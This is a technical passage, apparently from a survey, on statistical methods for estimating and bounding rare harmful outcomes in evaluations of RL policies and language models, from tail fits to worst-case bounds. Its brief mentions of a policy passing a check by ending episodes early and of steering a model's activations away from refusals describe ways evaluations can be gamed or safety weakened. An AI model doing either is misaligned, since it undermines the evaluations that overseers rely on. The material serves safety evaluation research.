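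The rule for ν limits this protection. The earlier example policy has zero cost in 90% of rollouts and a cost of 100 in the rest. Its mean cost of 10 is below the budget of 25, so every update lowers ν until the margin disappears. As the rule is written, EVO would eventually remove the protection against rare, large costs that leave the mean below the budget. While the margin lasts, EVO may push the policy away from such behaviour, and the low violation rates in the experiments suggest that it often does.

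Those low rates do not show that the fitted probabilities are accurate. If the fit makes violations look ten times as likely as they are, the policy becomes more cautious, violations fall, and training looks successful because of the error. Violations could also stay rare when the fit underestimates the tail, if another part of the algorithm, such as the limit on the mean, kept costs low.

The fitted quantity may also differ from the one needed for a safety evaluation. Gao and colleagues discount the cumulative cost by 1% per step, so a cost at step 500 has less than 1% of the weight of one at the start. A GPD fitted to discounted costs does not give the probability that the undiscounted sum exceeds the budget.

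To test the estimated probabilities, an evaluator would need to hold the policy fixed, fit the tail to a small sample, and compare the estimated probability of a violation with the violation rate in many fresh rollouts. If the true rate is 1 in 1,000, then 10,000 rollouts contain about ten violations, usually enough to detect an estimate that is wrong by a factor of three. With episodes of 1,000 steps, this takes about as much simulation as one EVO training run.

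## Forecasting rare language model outputs

Researchers have tested tail extrapolation more directly on language models. They study the probability that a query draws a harmful output, so the tail contains the few queries most likely to do so. They keep the model fixed, fit the tail to a small set of queries and compare the forecast with results from a much larger set.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* because an evaluation may contain only a thousand queries, while a deployed model may answer billions a day.

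### Scoring each query

A language model samples its outputs at random, so the same query can produce a refusal on one attempt and a harmful answer on the next. Jones and colleagues call the probability of a harmful answer the query's elicitation probability, p. It is informative even if an evaluation produces no harmful answers, because it distinguishes a query that would produce one in every 1,000 attempts on average from a query that would produce one in every billion.

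They convert each probability to a score,

ψ = −log(−log p),

which can take any value. A probability of 0.01% gives a score of −2.2, 1% gives −1.5 and 50% gives 0.4. The choice of scale comes from an analogy with training, where a model's loss, which is an average of −log p, falls roughly as a power of the computation spent. Searching more queries for the riskiest one might lower −log p in the same way.

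### From a Gumbel tail to a straight line

The Gumbel distribution is the limit for maxima whose shape parameter is zero. Its distribution function is exp(−exp(−(x − μ)/β)), so the probability of exceeding x is

1 − exp(−exp(−(x − μ)/β)) ≈ exp(−(x − μ)/β)

when x is large. The logarithm of this probability is a straight line in x with slope −1/β.

The highest score in a batch of B queries can follow a Gumbel distribution even if the individual scores do not. If it does, then for high x the probability that the highest score exceeds x is about B times S(x), the probability that a single score exceeds x. The line for log S(x) therefore has the same slope as the line for the highest score but is lower by log B. In peaks-over-threshold terms, the excesses over a high threshold are exponential with scale β.

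The forecast then takes four steps:

1. Score the m evaluation queries and keep the ten highest scores.
2. Estimate the survival probability S at the ith highest score as about i/m.
3. Fit the line log S = aψ + b to these ten points by least squares.
4. For N deployment queries, set S = 1/N and solve for the score, ψ = −(log N + b)/a. Convert it back to a probability with p = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

Suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability p of at least 0.01%, and β is 0.301. Each tenfold increase in the number of queries then halves −log p for the riskiest query, which is the same as taking the square root of p. The riskiest query in 1,000 has a probability of about 1%, the riskiest in 10,000 about 10%, and the riskiest in 100,000 about 32%.

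The limit theorem guarantees a nearly straight line only over a limited range. For normally distributed scores, which approach the limit slowly, a line fitted at one level overestimates the scores further into the tail.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 harmful targets and measured how likely each of four models was to respond with one specific harmful text. They used evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest such probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other queries.

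The baseline fits a normal distribution to all the evaluation scores, which is equivalent to fitting a log-normal distribution to −log p. The table gives average absolute errors in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast is off by a factor of ten.

| Forecast | Gumbel tail | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Probability for the riskiest query | 1.67 | 2.37 |
| Fraction of queries above a high probability | 0.80 | 3.66 |
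| Chance of at least one harmful output, from 1,000 evaluation queries | 1.29 | 2.52 |
| Probability of a misaligned multiple-choice answer under the riskiest system prompt | 0.06 | 0.12 |

The Gumbel forecast for the riskiest query was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal forecast. The Gumbel forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, but its average error was 1.67 orders of magnitude, so the remaining 28% of its forecasts must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average.

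The multiple-choice errors are small partly because many of the probabilities were already high. When no evaluation probability exceeded 0.5, the Gumbel error rose to 0.19 and the log-normal error to 0.28.

More evaluation data helped the Gumbel method most. With 100 evaluation queries and 10,000 deployment queries, its error was 2.15, slightly worse than the log-normal's 2.10. With 1,000 evaluation queries, the Gumbel error fell to 1.29 and the log-normal error to 2.03.

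Jones and colleagues warn that a forecast based on ten scores is sensitive to which queries are in the evaluation set, and that the set may be too small to reach the extreme tail. The choice of queries mattered in their own results, where averaging the forecasts of the fraction of risky queries over many random evaluation sets reduced the error from 0.80 to 0.38. A developer with only one evaluation set cannot average this way, and the method provides no uncertainty interval.

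The comparison with the log-normal mainly shows the benefit of fitting the highest scores instead of all of them. It also does not test the choice of tail type, since both methods imply a limiting shape parameter of zero.

### Where the straight line fails

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) independently tested the forecast on real user prompts from a public dataset, all marked as toxic. The risk was the probability that a response begins with an offensive word. The forecast for the riskiest prompt was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters.

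They attribute the forecast's error to three causes. The first is noise, which remains even if the tail is exactly straight. With 44 evaluation queries and 891 deployment queries, the root mean squared error is about 3.2β. The forecast is also about β too high on average, as if the deployment were 2.7 times its actual size. This bias may help explain why only a third of Jones and colleagues' forecasts were too low.

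Curvature is the second cause. The forecast tends to be too low if the tail of the scores is heavier than exponential, and too high if it is lighter.

The third is a rare kind of query that appears in deployment but not in the evaluation set. Schwarzer and Niekum built a test in which 0.32% of queries were of this kind, so an evaluation set of 44 queries usually contained none. For one group of queries, the root mean squared error over 200 random splits was 5.3 orders of magnitude.

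This may also explain why the two studies found errors in opposite directions. Jones and colleagues generated the queries for each target from a single source, whereas real users' prompts are more varied and more likely to include rare, risky kinds.

### Fixing the tail type or estimating it

The Gumbel method sets the shape parameter to zero, whereas a full GPD fit estimates it. Fixing it greatly reduces the variance of a long extrapolation. Let k be the number of scores used, and let L = log(kN/m) measure the distance extrapolated. If the true shape is zero and the analyst uses maximum likelihood, the large-sample variances of the forecast score are approximately

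shape fixed: β²L²/k,

shape estimated: β²L²[1 + (L/2 − 1)²]/k.

With the ten highest of 1,000 scores and a deployment of 100,000 queries, L is 6.9 and estimating the shape makes the variance seven times as large. In the earlier example, where the riskiest query has a probability of 32%, one standard error either side runs from 11% to 55% with the shape fixed. With the shape estimated, it runs from 0.1% to 82%. (The least-squares line is noisier than maximum likelihood, so its range would be wider than the first of these.)

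Assuming a shape of zero biases the estimate if the true shape is not zero. In the next table, the threshold and scale are the same as in the example, and we assume enough data to remove sampling noise.

| True shape of the scores' tail | True probability for the riskiest query in 100,000 | Forecast with the shape fixed at zero |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 5% | 20% |
| 0 | 32% | 32% |
| 0.2 | 90% | 50% |

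A heavy tail therefore produces the more dangerous error, an underestimate.

For shapes near zero, the squared bias from fixing the shape is approximately β²L²ξ²(L/2 − 1)². This is less than the variance saved when |ξ| is less than 1/√k. With ten scores, that limit is about 0.32, which is also the standard error of an estimated shape. Fixing the shape is therefore reasonable with ten scores, because they are too few to reliably detect a departure from zero that is small enough to ignore. With 100 scores, the limit falls to 0.1 and estimating the shape becomes more attractive.

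Schwarzer and Niekum note that a GPD fit reduces the bias from curvature if its shape is correct, but does not help when a rare kind of query is missing from the sample.

### Estimating each query's risk with fewer samples

Both approaches need an accurate elicitation probability for each query. Jones and colleagues mostly used the probability of one specific text, which takes little compute but leaves out every other wording of the same harmful answer. The alternative is to sample many outputs and count the harmful ones, which takes a lot of compute when harmful outputs are rare.

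In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) use importance sampling to reduce the number of samples needed. They sample from a version of the model altered to be less safe, which produces harmful outputs more often, and reweight the results to match the original model. The weights are the same kind used in the earlier correction for old policies.

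They create the altered model by shifting the original's internal activations in a direction that makes refusals less likely. A large shift produces more harmful outputs but also makes the weights more variable. To limit this variability, they can blend the two models' predictions or return to the original model after the first few words. They choose the settings on a tenth of the queries and use them for every query.

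On 313 harmful queries and five open models, estimates from 1,000 samples mostly agreed with counts from 10,000. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than counting, and 500 were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. At that probability, 500 samples would include no harmful output 95% of the time. For the rarest harms, even 10,000 samples contain only about one event, so the counts are a rough benchmark. The method also requires access to the model's weights and a reliable automatic judge of harm.

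In *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri extrapolate within a single query instead. They blend a model with a less safe variant, measure how often the blends comply with a harmful request, then fit a straight line to the logarithm of that rate and extend it to the original model. In a test on one model, the method beat importance sampling at identifying which requests would succeed at least once in 100,000 attempts. The test did not measure the accuracy of the estimated probabilities.

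### Forecasting the riskiest held-out query

Angell and colleagues then used their estimates to forecast risk on unseen queries. They had a language model write 25 paraphrases of each of 309 questions, which gave 7,725 queries, and randomly assigned 30% to an evaluation set and 70% to a held-out set. If F(τ) is the fraction of evaluation queries with a risk of at most τ, the forecast probability that at least one of N new queries exceeds τ is

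1 − F(τ)^N.

The paper takes F directly from the evaluation set and fits no tail, although it presents this as an application of extreme value theory. It reports good agreement between the forecast and the held-out queries in a graph but gives no numerical error. The result is therefore better evidence for the risk estimates than for any method of extrapolation.

The formula cannot extrapolate beyond the highest evaluation risk. Once τ reaches that value, F is one and the forecast is zero, even though a random split puts the riskiest of all 7,725 queries in the held-out set 70% of the time. When τ is just below that value, one of about 2,300 evaluation queries exceeds it, and the forecast for the roughly 5,400 held-out queries is 90%. A fitted tail would replace this sudden drop from 90% to zero with a gradual decline, but it would require an assumption about the tail's shape.

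The two sets also shared almost every question, since the chance that all 25 paraphrases of a given question fall in the held-out set is about 1 in 7,500. The test therefore covers new wordings of the same questions, which matter because paraphrasing could change a query's risk by several orders of magnitude. Testing forecasts for new questions would require keeping all the paraphrases of each question on the same side of the split.

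### Changes in users or in the model

Held-out queries from the same source can show whether a line fitted to 1,000 scores still holds at 90,000, and whether the forecasts are usually too high or too low. They cannot show whether the line holds at a billion queries, and they provide little evidence about kinds of query too rare to appear in either set.

Evaluation queries stop representing deployment queries when users change how they query the model. People may use it for new purposes, and attackers may adapt their queries to its weaknesses. Jones and colleagues did not test such changes. Schwarzer and Niekum drew the evaluation queries from only the mildest of their prompt families and the deployment queries from the others, and the squared forecast error rose from 3.1 to 13.8.

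Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two query distributions can be almost identical by standard measures and still have very different highest scores, so checking that the new queries resemble the old ones on average is not enough. In their construction, an average of only two queries in the whole deployment come from a new, riskier group.

A limit on the change in the tail itself would be more useful. If high scores are at most ρ times as common in deployment as in evaluation, a developer can run the forecast for ρN queries instead of N. In the earlier example, allowing for a tenfold increase raises the forecast from 32% to 56%. But the developer cannot estimate ρ from the evaluation data alone and needs information about the new users.

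*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) similarly found that estimates of the probability of excessively long or repetitive responses varied substantially across several artificial prompt distributions. The paper presents its results as reference measures for comparing models, not as estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in deployment.

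Updating a model changes its elicitation probabilities even if its users stay the same. The developer can rescore the old queries and refit the line, but the earlier evidence that the line was straight came from the previous model. Schwarzer and Niekum showed that a small change to a model can alter the tail's shape. They fine-tuned a model to make its highest scores easier to forecast, which cut the squared error on toxic user prompts by a factor of 3.2 while barely changing the start of its responses to ordinary prompts. An update made for another purpose could make the forecast worse.

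## Bounding the tail by counting and worst-case shapes

An evaluator who distrusts a fitted tail can use the observed rollouts to put an upper bound on the probability of a violation, which is easier than estimating it. Such bounds don't require a fitted GPD, but they need something else instead, such as many more rollouts, a known maximum cost or a weaker assumption about the tail's shape.

### Exact bounds from a count

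Suppose v of n independent rollouts are violations. The Clopper–Pearson upper bound is the value of p at which v or fewer violations would occur with probability δ₀:

Σ (n choose j) p^j (1 − p)^(n − j) = δ₀, with j running from 0 to v.

If the true risk were higher than this, so few violations would be even less likely. Whatever the sample size and the true risk, the bound falls below the truth with probability at most δ₀. With no violations, it simplifies to

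1 − δ₀^(1/n).

| Rollouts, none of them a violation | 95% upper bound on the risk |
|---|---|
| 16 | 17% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 64 | 4.6% |
| 200 | 1.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

The bound is close to 3/n when n is large, so showing that a risk is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean rollouts. A single violation raises the requirement to about 47,000. Estimating a risk of that size to within 10% would take about 11 million rollouts by the formula of Ahn and colleagues. *REIN* (2026) applies the zero-count formula to questions that a language model never answers correctly. After 64 wrong answers, the chance of a correct one could still be as high as 4.57%.

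In the earlier evaluation with 200 rollouts and a budget of 60, the GPD fit gave an estimate of 2.8 in 10,000, with a 95% profile likelihood interval whose upper limit was 7 in 1,000. The upper limit of the matching two-sided Clopper–Pearson interval is 18 in 1,000, so even if the GPD is exactly right, it lowers the upper limit by a factor of only about 2.6. The advantage would be greater for a budget of 200. The counting limit would still be 18 in 1,000, because it uses only the fact that no rollout exceeded the budget and ignores how far below it they stayed.

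The bound assumes independent rollouts. If 200 clean rollouts came from only 50 layouts, and rollouts on the same layout had nearly identical costs, the bound would be 5.8% instead of 1.5%.

### Counting failures of policies and language models

*CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) uses Clopper–Pearson bounds to test policies that a vendor supplies as a closed program or a remote service. An episode fails if its total cost exceeds the budget or if the policy does not achieve its goal. The second condition stops a policy from passing by ending episodes early, before much cost accumulates. The evaluator resets the simulator to a new random state before each episode to keep the episodes independent.

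They also add noise to the policy's observations and actions, calculate a separate bound for each combination of noise levels, and approve the combination if its bound is within a stated tolerance. With a tolerance of 5% and 90% confidence, 45 failure-free episodes are enough. But that confidence applies to each combination separately. To be 90% confident in 100 approved combinations at once, an evaluator would need about 135 failure-free episodes for each.

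*Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends the Clopper–Pearson method as a safe default for pass-or-fail results from a fixed policy on one task. The usual normal approximation works poorly when failures are rare. If no failures are observed, it gives an interval of zero width, which wrongly implies that the risk is known to be zero.

Hoeffding's inequality, another common choice, is valid here but gives a much looser bound because it does not use the low variance of rare events. For 200 clean rollouts, its bound is 8.7%, nearly six times the Clopper–Pearson bound. Showing a risk below 1 in 10,000 with Hoeffding's inequality would take about 150 million clean rollouts. *COIN* (2025), a method for deciding which questions a model should answer, derives both Hoeffding and Clopper–Pearson bounds on the model's error rate.

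Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, apply Clopper–Pearson intervals to the probability that a language model gives a harmful answer to one fixed prompt. In their example, the model gave no harmful answers at a low temperature (the setting that controls how random its outputs are), so the interval's lower limit was zero. At a higher temperature it gave four, and the interval jumped after each one.

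They therefore developed a different method for the lower limit. It searches the tree of possible answers, steering towards harmful ones, and adds up the model's exact probabilities for the harmful answers it finds. This sum cannot exceed the total probability of a harmful answer, so the limit is certain to hold, rather than 95% or 99% likely to, provided that the classifier labels answers correctly. The method can prove that a prompt is dangerous but not that it is safe, because the search may miss most of the harmful answers.

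### Bounds on quantiles

Sorting the costs gives a similar bound on a quantile. At least 10% of all possible rollouts cost as much as the 90% quantile or more. A sample of 200 therefore contains 20 or more such rollouts on average, and the chance that it contains fewer than 13 is only about 3%. If it contains at least 13, the 13th highest cost in the sample is at or above the quantile. This makes the 13th highest cost an upper bound on the 90% quantile with at least 95% confidence.

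The bound is the fifth highest cost for the 95% quantile and the highest cost for the 98% quantile. The method does not assume that costs are continuous, so it also works with ties and whole-number costs.

In the worked evaluation, the 95% bound on the 90% quantile would be the 13th highest cost, about 22, which is close to the fitted value of 20. The bound on the 98% quantile would be the highest cost in the sample, 47, well above the fitted value of 29. For quantiles above 98.5%, no cost in a sample of 200 is a valid 95% bound. Bounding the 99% quantile requires at least 299 rollouts, and the 99.9% quantile at least 2,995.

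### CVaR and the cost ceiling

No such method can bound the CVaR if costs have no upper limit. However many rollouts an evaluator runs, an event too rare to appear in them could have a high enough cost to make the CVaR arbitrarily large.

With a ceiling, bounds are possible. Brown (2007), in *Large deviations bounds for estimating conditional value-at-risk*, proved that for bounded costs, the chance of a given error in the usual CVaR estimate falls exponentially as the sample grows. Thomas and Learned-Miller published an alternative in 2019 that works in two steps:

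1. Allow for sampling error in the whole distribution. With probability at least 1 − δ₀, the true distribution function is nowhere more than ε = √(log(1/δ₀)/(2n)) below the observed one.
2. Find the worst distribution within that margin. It takes a probability of ε from the lowest costs and moves it to the ceiling, M.

The worst fraction α of this distribution consists of a probability ε at the ceiling and the highest α − ε of the sample. The bound is therefore

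CVaR_α ≤ (εM + S)/α,

where S is the contribution of the highest α − ε of the sample to its mean cost. If ε is at least α, the bound is simply the ceiling.

For the worst 10% of costs, with 200 rollouts and 95% confidence, the margin ε is 0.087, so the ceiling gets 87% of the weight. If the costs follow the fitted model from the worked evaluation, their CVaR for the worst 10% is 25.6, but the bound is 871 with the speed-limit tasks' ceiling of 1,000. The ceiling contributes 865 of that and the observed costs about 5.

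This upper bound depends on the highest possible cost but not the lowest. *Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk Errata* (Thomas, 2020) corrects the 2019 paper, which said that the bound did not depend on the highest. The bound's width grows as 1/α, whereas the width of Brown's grows only as 1/√α, which favours Brown's bound when α is very small. However, only Brown's bound requires continuous costs. *Bounding Conditional Value-at-Risk via Auxiliary Distributions with Bounded Discrepancies* (2025) bounds the CVaR of one distribution using the CVaR of a similar one, and derives the Thomas and Learned-Miller bounds as a special case.

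*PAC-Bayesian Bound for the Conditional Value at Risk* (2020) reduces the influence of the ceiling. In earlier bounds, the main error term is proportional to the full range of costs. The paper replaces that range with the CVaR, which is much smaller when typical bad episodes stay far below the ceiling. The unknown CVaR then appears on both sides of the inequality. The paper notes that this makes the bound awkward to compute, but an evaluator can solve the inequality as a quadratic. The table compares the two approaches for the same example, assuming that the sample matches the fitted model exactly.

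| Rollouts | Ceiling 100, ε moved to the ceiling | Ceiling 100, range replaced by CVaR | Ceiling 1,000, ε moved to the ceiling | Ceiling 1,000, range replaced by CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 92 | no useful bound | 871 | no useful bound |
| 2,000 | 47 | 44 | 294 | 104 |
| 20,000 | 32 | 30 | 110 | 40 |

With 20,000 rollouts and a ceiling of 1,000, the second approach gives a bound within 60% of the true value of 25.6. With 200 rollouts, neither approach gives much more information than the ceiling alone. Clipping the costs would lower the ceiling, but the bound would then apply only to the clipped costs.

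### Checking after every rollout

All these bounds assume that the evaluator chose the sample size in advance. Suppose an evaluator recalculates the 95% Clopper–Pearson bound after every rollout and approves the policy as soon as the bound falls below 1%. A policy can pass after 299 rollouts with no violations, 473 with one, 628 with two, 773 with three or 913 with four. If its true risk is exactly 1%, it passes at one of these points about 12% of the time, instead of the intended 5%, and it will eventually pass if testing continues long enough.

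A confidence sequence avoids this problem. It is a series of bounds, one for each sample size, that are all correct at once with probability at least 1 − δ₀, so the evaluator can check the results at any time and stop for any reason.

One way to build such a sequence is to bet against the claim that the risk is at least r₀, starting with an imaginary stake of 1. The evaluator chooses a lower risk, p₁, and multiplies the stake by (1 − p₁)/(1 − r₀) after each clean rollout and by p₁/r₀ after each violation. If the risk is r₀ or more, no bet has a positive expected gain, so by Ville's inequality the chance that the stake ever reaches 1/δ₀ is at most δ₀. With δ₀ = 0.05, the evaluator can reject the claim with 95% confidence once the stake reaches 20. Repeating the calculation for every possible r₀ gives the confidence sequence.

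The cost depends on the choice of p₁, as the table shows for r₀ = 1 in 1,000.

| Test | Rollouts needed with no violations | Rollouts needed with one violation |
|---|---|---|
| Clopper–Pearson, sample size fixed in advance | 3,000 | 4,700 |
| Bet with p₁ = 0 | 3,000 | never succeeds |
| Bet with p₁ = r₀/2 | 6,000 | 7,400 |
| Half the stake on each bet | 3,500 | 8,800 |

Betting on a risk of zero allows unlimited checking without loosening the bound, but one violation wipes out the stake. A more cautious bet survives violations but needs more clean rollouts to reach the same bound. After 3,000 clean rollouts, the cautious bet with p₁ = r₀/2 gives a bound of 2 in 1,000, twice the fixed-sample bound. Splitting the stake between the two bets keeps most of the first bet's speed and some of the second's protection. Similar bets can bound the mean of a cost that has a known ceiling, or test costs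 against a reference distribution.

### When the policy changes between checks

The bets remain fair if the policy changes during the test, because each one depends only on the risk of the policy that produced that rollout. But a stake of 20 is then evidence only that at least one of the policies had a risk below r₀, not necessarily the latest. The stake could grow under a safe early policy and still be high when a dangerous one replaces it.

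To certify the current policy, an evaluator has to restart the bet after each update and use only new rollouts. For all the certificates to be correct together with 95% confidence, the evaluator also has to divide the permitted 5% error among the policies. One scheme gives the jth policy 0.05/(j(j + 1)), which adds up to at most 0.05 however many updates follow. The 100th policy would then need about 12,200 rollouts without a violation to show a risk below 1 in 1,000. With 200 rollouts per update, its bound could not fall below about 5.9%. Saving the rollouts for the final policy is more practical.

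*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) addresses a related problem in which agents modify themselves and reuse the same benchmark to judge each change. It bounds the improvement instead of the failure rate. If d is the probability that a change alters the pass-or-fail result on a task, and q is the probability that an altered result goes from fail to pass, the expected improvement is (2q − 1)d. The paper combines lower confidence bounds on these quantities and adds successive improvements to a running total that never falls.

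Suppose a change alters the result on 20 of 200 tasks, 16 of them for the better. The observed improvement is 6 percentage points. The Clopper–Pearson lower limits, each with a 2.5% chance of error, are 0.563 for q, the share of altered results that improve, and 0.062 for d, the share of tasks whose results are altered. The guaranteed improvement, d(2q − 1) at these limits, is therefore only about 0.8 points.

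### The worst convex tail

The methods so far assume almost nothing about the shape of the tail. *Tail Analysis without Parametric Models* (Lam and Mottet, 2015) adds one assumption, that the probability density is convex beyond some cost a. A convex density falls more and more gently and has no bumps. The normal, lognormal, exponential and Pareto densities are all convex far enough into the tail, as is the density of a GPD with any shape parameter above −1/2.

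They use three facts about the distribution at a: the probability β of exceeding it, the density η there and the slope −ν of the density. They then look for the tail f that makes the event of interest as likely as possible:

maximise ∫ h(x)f(x) dx over x ≥ a,

subject to ∫ f(x) dx = β, f(a) = η, an initial slope of at least −ν, and f convex and never negative.

Here h(x) is one if the cost x counts as the event and zero otherwise. There are infinitely many possible tails, but Lam and Mottet prove that the worst one consists of at most three straight lines, or two for events such as a cost between two limits. A computer can find it by searching over a single number. In some cases no tail reaches the maximum, and tails only approach it as their last line becomes longer and flatter.

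β, η and ν are usually unknown. Lam and Mottet estimate them by smoothing the observed data, use resampling to get a joint 95% confidence region, and take the worst tail over that region. Their method needs data near the point a but hardly any beyond it.

The method was tested on lognormal samples of 200 values each. In one sample, no data fell between 4 and 5. The true probability of a value in that range was 2.1 in 1,000, and the worst-case bound was 8.8 in 1,000. The 95% interval from a GPD fit reached only 1.1 in 1,000, so it excluded the true value. The table gives results from 100 samples, with probabilities per 1,000. Coverage is the share of samples in which the true probability fell within the method's bound or interval.

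| Range | True probability | Mean worst-case bound | Coverage, worst case | Mean GPD upper limit | Coverage, GPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 5 | 2.14 | 10.3 | 94% | 3.87 | 62% |
| 5 to 6 | 0.47 | 6.1 | 99% | 1.27 | 53% |
| 6 to 7 | 0.12 | 4.3 | 100% | 0.55 | 51% |
| 9 to 10 | 0.0035 | 2.3 | 100% | 0.10 | 37% |

The comparison is relevant to safety evaluations because the GPD threshold leaves about 24 exceedances per sample. The GPD limits were too low in many samples, whereas the worst-case bounds almost always held. But the worst-case bounds are loose, and for the range from 9 to 10 they average more than 600 times the true probability. Tail fitting can also do better than these GPD results, since Lam and Mottet used the delta method and did not test profile likelihood intervals.

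They used the Danish fire losses to bound the expected payout of a reinsurance contract that covers the part of a loss between 50 and 200 million kroner. The worst-case bound was 1.99 million, and the GPD interval ran from −0.03 to 0.23 million. They recommend the GPD to modellers who want the order of magnitude, and the worst-case bound to those who want a guarantee.

### Why convexity hardly helps with violations

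Lam and Mottet's examples concern costs within a range or payouts with a cap. A violation is different because it includes every cost above the budget, however high. For a budget d at least η/ν above a, their solution reduces to

P(C > d) ≤ β − η²/(2ν).

The right-hand side does not contain d. A long, nearly flat tail is convex, so the convexity assumption allows the remaining probability to lie at arbitrarily high costs.

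If the convex region in the worked evaluation starts at a = 20 and the fitted model is exact there, then β = 0.1, η = 0.02 and ν = 0.0044, and the bound on the probability of a violation is 5.5% whether the budget is 60 or 600. Counting gives a bound of 1.5% for both budgets, assuming no violations in 200 rollouts, and requires no assumption about shape. Allowing for errors in β, η and ν would raise the convex bound further. Starting the convex region further out would lower β but leave only a few rollouts for estimating the density and its slope.

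The assumption does not help bound CVaR either. Lam and Mottet prove that the worst case is infinite for any quantity that keeps growing as a power of the cost, including the average cost beyond a. An evaluator would need to add a ceiling on the cost to get a finite bound.

### The worst tail near a fitted one

Blanchet and Murthy (2016), in *On distributionally robust extreme value analysis*, keep the extreme-value model but do not assume that it is exactly right. They fit a generalised extreme value distribution, the counterpart of the GPD for the maxima of blocks of data, and consider every distribution close to it. The worst-case probability of exceeding x is

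sup{P(X > x) : D_s(P, P_fit) ≤ R},

where D_s is the Rényi divergence of order s, a measure of how much one distribution differs from another, and R is the permitted difference.

The choice of s affects the far tail more than the choice of R does. Setting s = 1 gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the most common measure. Blanchet and Murthy prove that the permitted distributions then include some with tails so heavy that the worst-case CVaR may be infinite, however small R is. For s > 1, the worst-case tail is lighter, with a shape of ξs/(s − 1), where ξ is the fitted shape. They suggest choosing s so that this value equals the upper confidence limit for the shape, and estimating R from the distance between the data and the fitted model.

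When the method was applied to 48 annual rainfall maxima from south-west England, the fitted shape was 0.11. The estimated level that daily rainfall exceeds about once in 100 years was 98.6 mm, with a 95% margin of 17.7 mm. With s = 2 and R = 0.05, the worst-case level was about 132 mm, which under the fitted model rainfall would exceed only about once in 670 years.

When s = 2, the worst-case probability has a simple formula. If the fitted probability is P₀, it is

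P₀ + √((e^R − 1)P₀(1 − P₀)).

With the same R of 0.05, the earlier estimate of 2.8 in 10,000 for a cost above 60 rises to 4.1 in 1,000. That is about 15 times as high and above the tolerance of 1 in 1,000, so the policy would fail.

In another test, Blanchet and Murthy simulated 2,000 values from a heavy-tailed distribution, added 50 to every value above 5, which left a gap between 5 and 55, and then estimated the 99.9% quantile. For most block sizes, the ordinary 95% intervals were far below the true value. The worst-case estimate was above the true value for every block size, though often by a wide margin. About 17% of the values lay beyond the gap, so the data contained plenty of evidence of these larger values.

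The method has a serious weakness when the fitted shape is negative, because the fitted tail then has a ceiling. Every distribution within the permitted distance must assign zero probability to costs above that ceiling, so if the ceiling is below the budget, the worst-case probability of a violation is still zero. With 20 exceedances, negative shape estimates are common even when the true tail has no ceiling. The estimate of R also comes from the observed data, so it cannot measure the model's error beyond their range.

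### The same bounds with a hidden fault

The policy discussed earlier has a hidden fault that produces a cost of 300 in one rollout in 1,000. The table shows what each method gives for the probability of a cost above 200 if the fault does not appear in 200 rollouts, using the earlier fitted model.

| Method | Probability of a cost above 200 |
|---|---|
| True value | 1 in 1,000 |
| Fitted GPD | 1 in 42 million |
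| Worst case near the fitted model (s = 2, R = 0.05) | about 1 in 29,000 |
| Counting, 95% upper bound | 1 in 67 |
| Worst convex tail from a cost of 20 | 1 in 18 |

The worst-case estimate over distributions near the fitted model is still about 29 times too low. Counting gives a correct bound because it goes no lower than 1 in 67, the limit of what 200 rollouts without a violation can support. The bound that assumes a convex tail density is also above the true rate, but only because it is so loose. The fault puts a bump in the density, which violates the convexity assumption.

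None of these methods detects the fault. Lowering the counting bound to 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 clean rollouts, and the fault would probably appear in a sample that large.

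## Comparing rollout costs with a safe reference distribution

An evaluator can specify an acceptable distribution of episode costs, called the reference distribution, and check whether the observed costs could have come from it, instead of estimating how heavy the cost tail is. The reference might be a written specification, for example that 90% of rollouts have zero cost and at most 1% exceed the budget, or it might come from many rollouts of an already trusted policy. Either way, the evaluator sets the reference before collecting the new rollouts and does not need to estimate a shape parameter from a handful of exceedances.

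The usual statistical test is awkward for approving a policy, though, because it assumes that costs match the reference unless the data show otherwise. A small sample rarely provides enough evidence to reject that assumption, so a dangerous policy can pass because the evaluator ran too few rollouts. With a Clopper–Pearson bound, a policy tested on too few rollouts fails because the bound is high.

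### How many rollouts a comparison needs

Suppose the reference allows violations in p₀ = 1% of rollouts and a new policy has them in p₁ = 3%. The evaluator wants a test that raises a false alarm at most 5% of the time and detects the increase 80% of the time. The normal approximation gives

n ≈ [(1.645√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁)))/(p₁ − p₀)]²,

or about 240 rollouts. An exact binomial test needs slightly more, about 260, and raises the alarm at six violations.

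Training algorithms evaluate a policy on far fewer rollouts. In a batch of 16, the chance of seeing no violation is 85% at the reference rate and 61% at the tripled rate, so most batches from either policy look the same.

Using all the costs, not only the violations, can reduce the number of rollouts needed. Suppose costs are exponentially distributed under both the reference and the new policy. A 31% rise in the mean cost then raises the violation rate from 1% to 3%, and a test on the average cost can detect the change with about 80 rollouts. But this reduction depends on the same assumption as tail fitting, that extreme costs move together with ordinary ones. If a separate fault causes the extra violations, the evaluator again needs about 240 rollouts.

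### Which differences each test detects

Most classical tests, including the Kolmogorov–Smirnov and Anderson–Darling tests already used for choosing thresholds, compare the observed distribution function, Fₙ, with the reference's, F. The Anderson–Darling statistic is a weighted average of the squared gap between them. Hoffmann and Börner (2018), in *The risk function of the goodness-of-fit tests for tail models*, study a version for the upper tail,

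n ∫ (Fₙ − F)²/(1 − F)^b dF.

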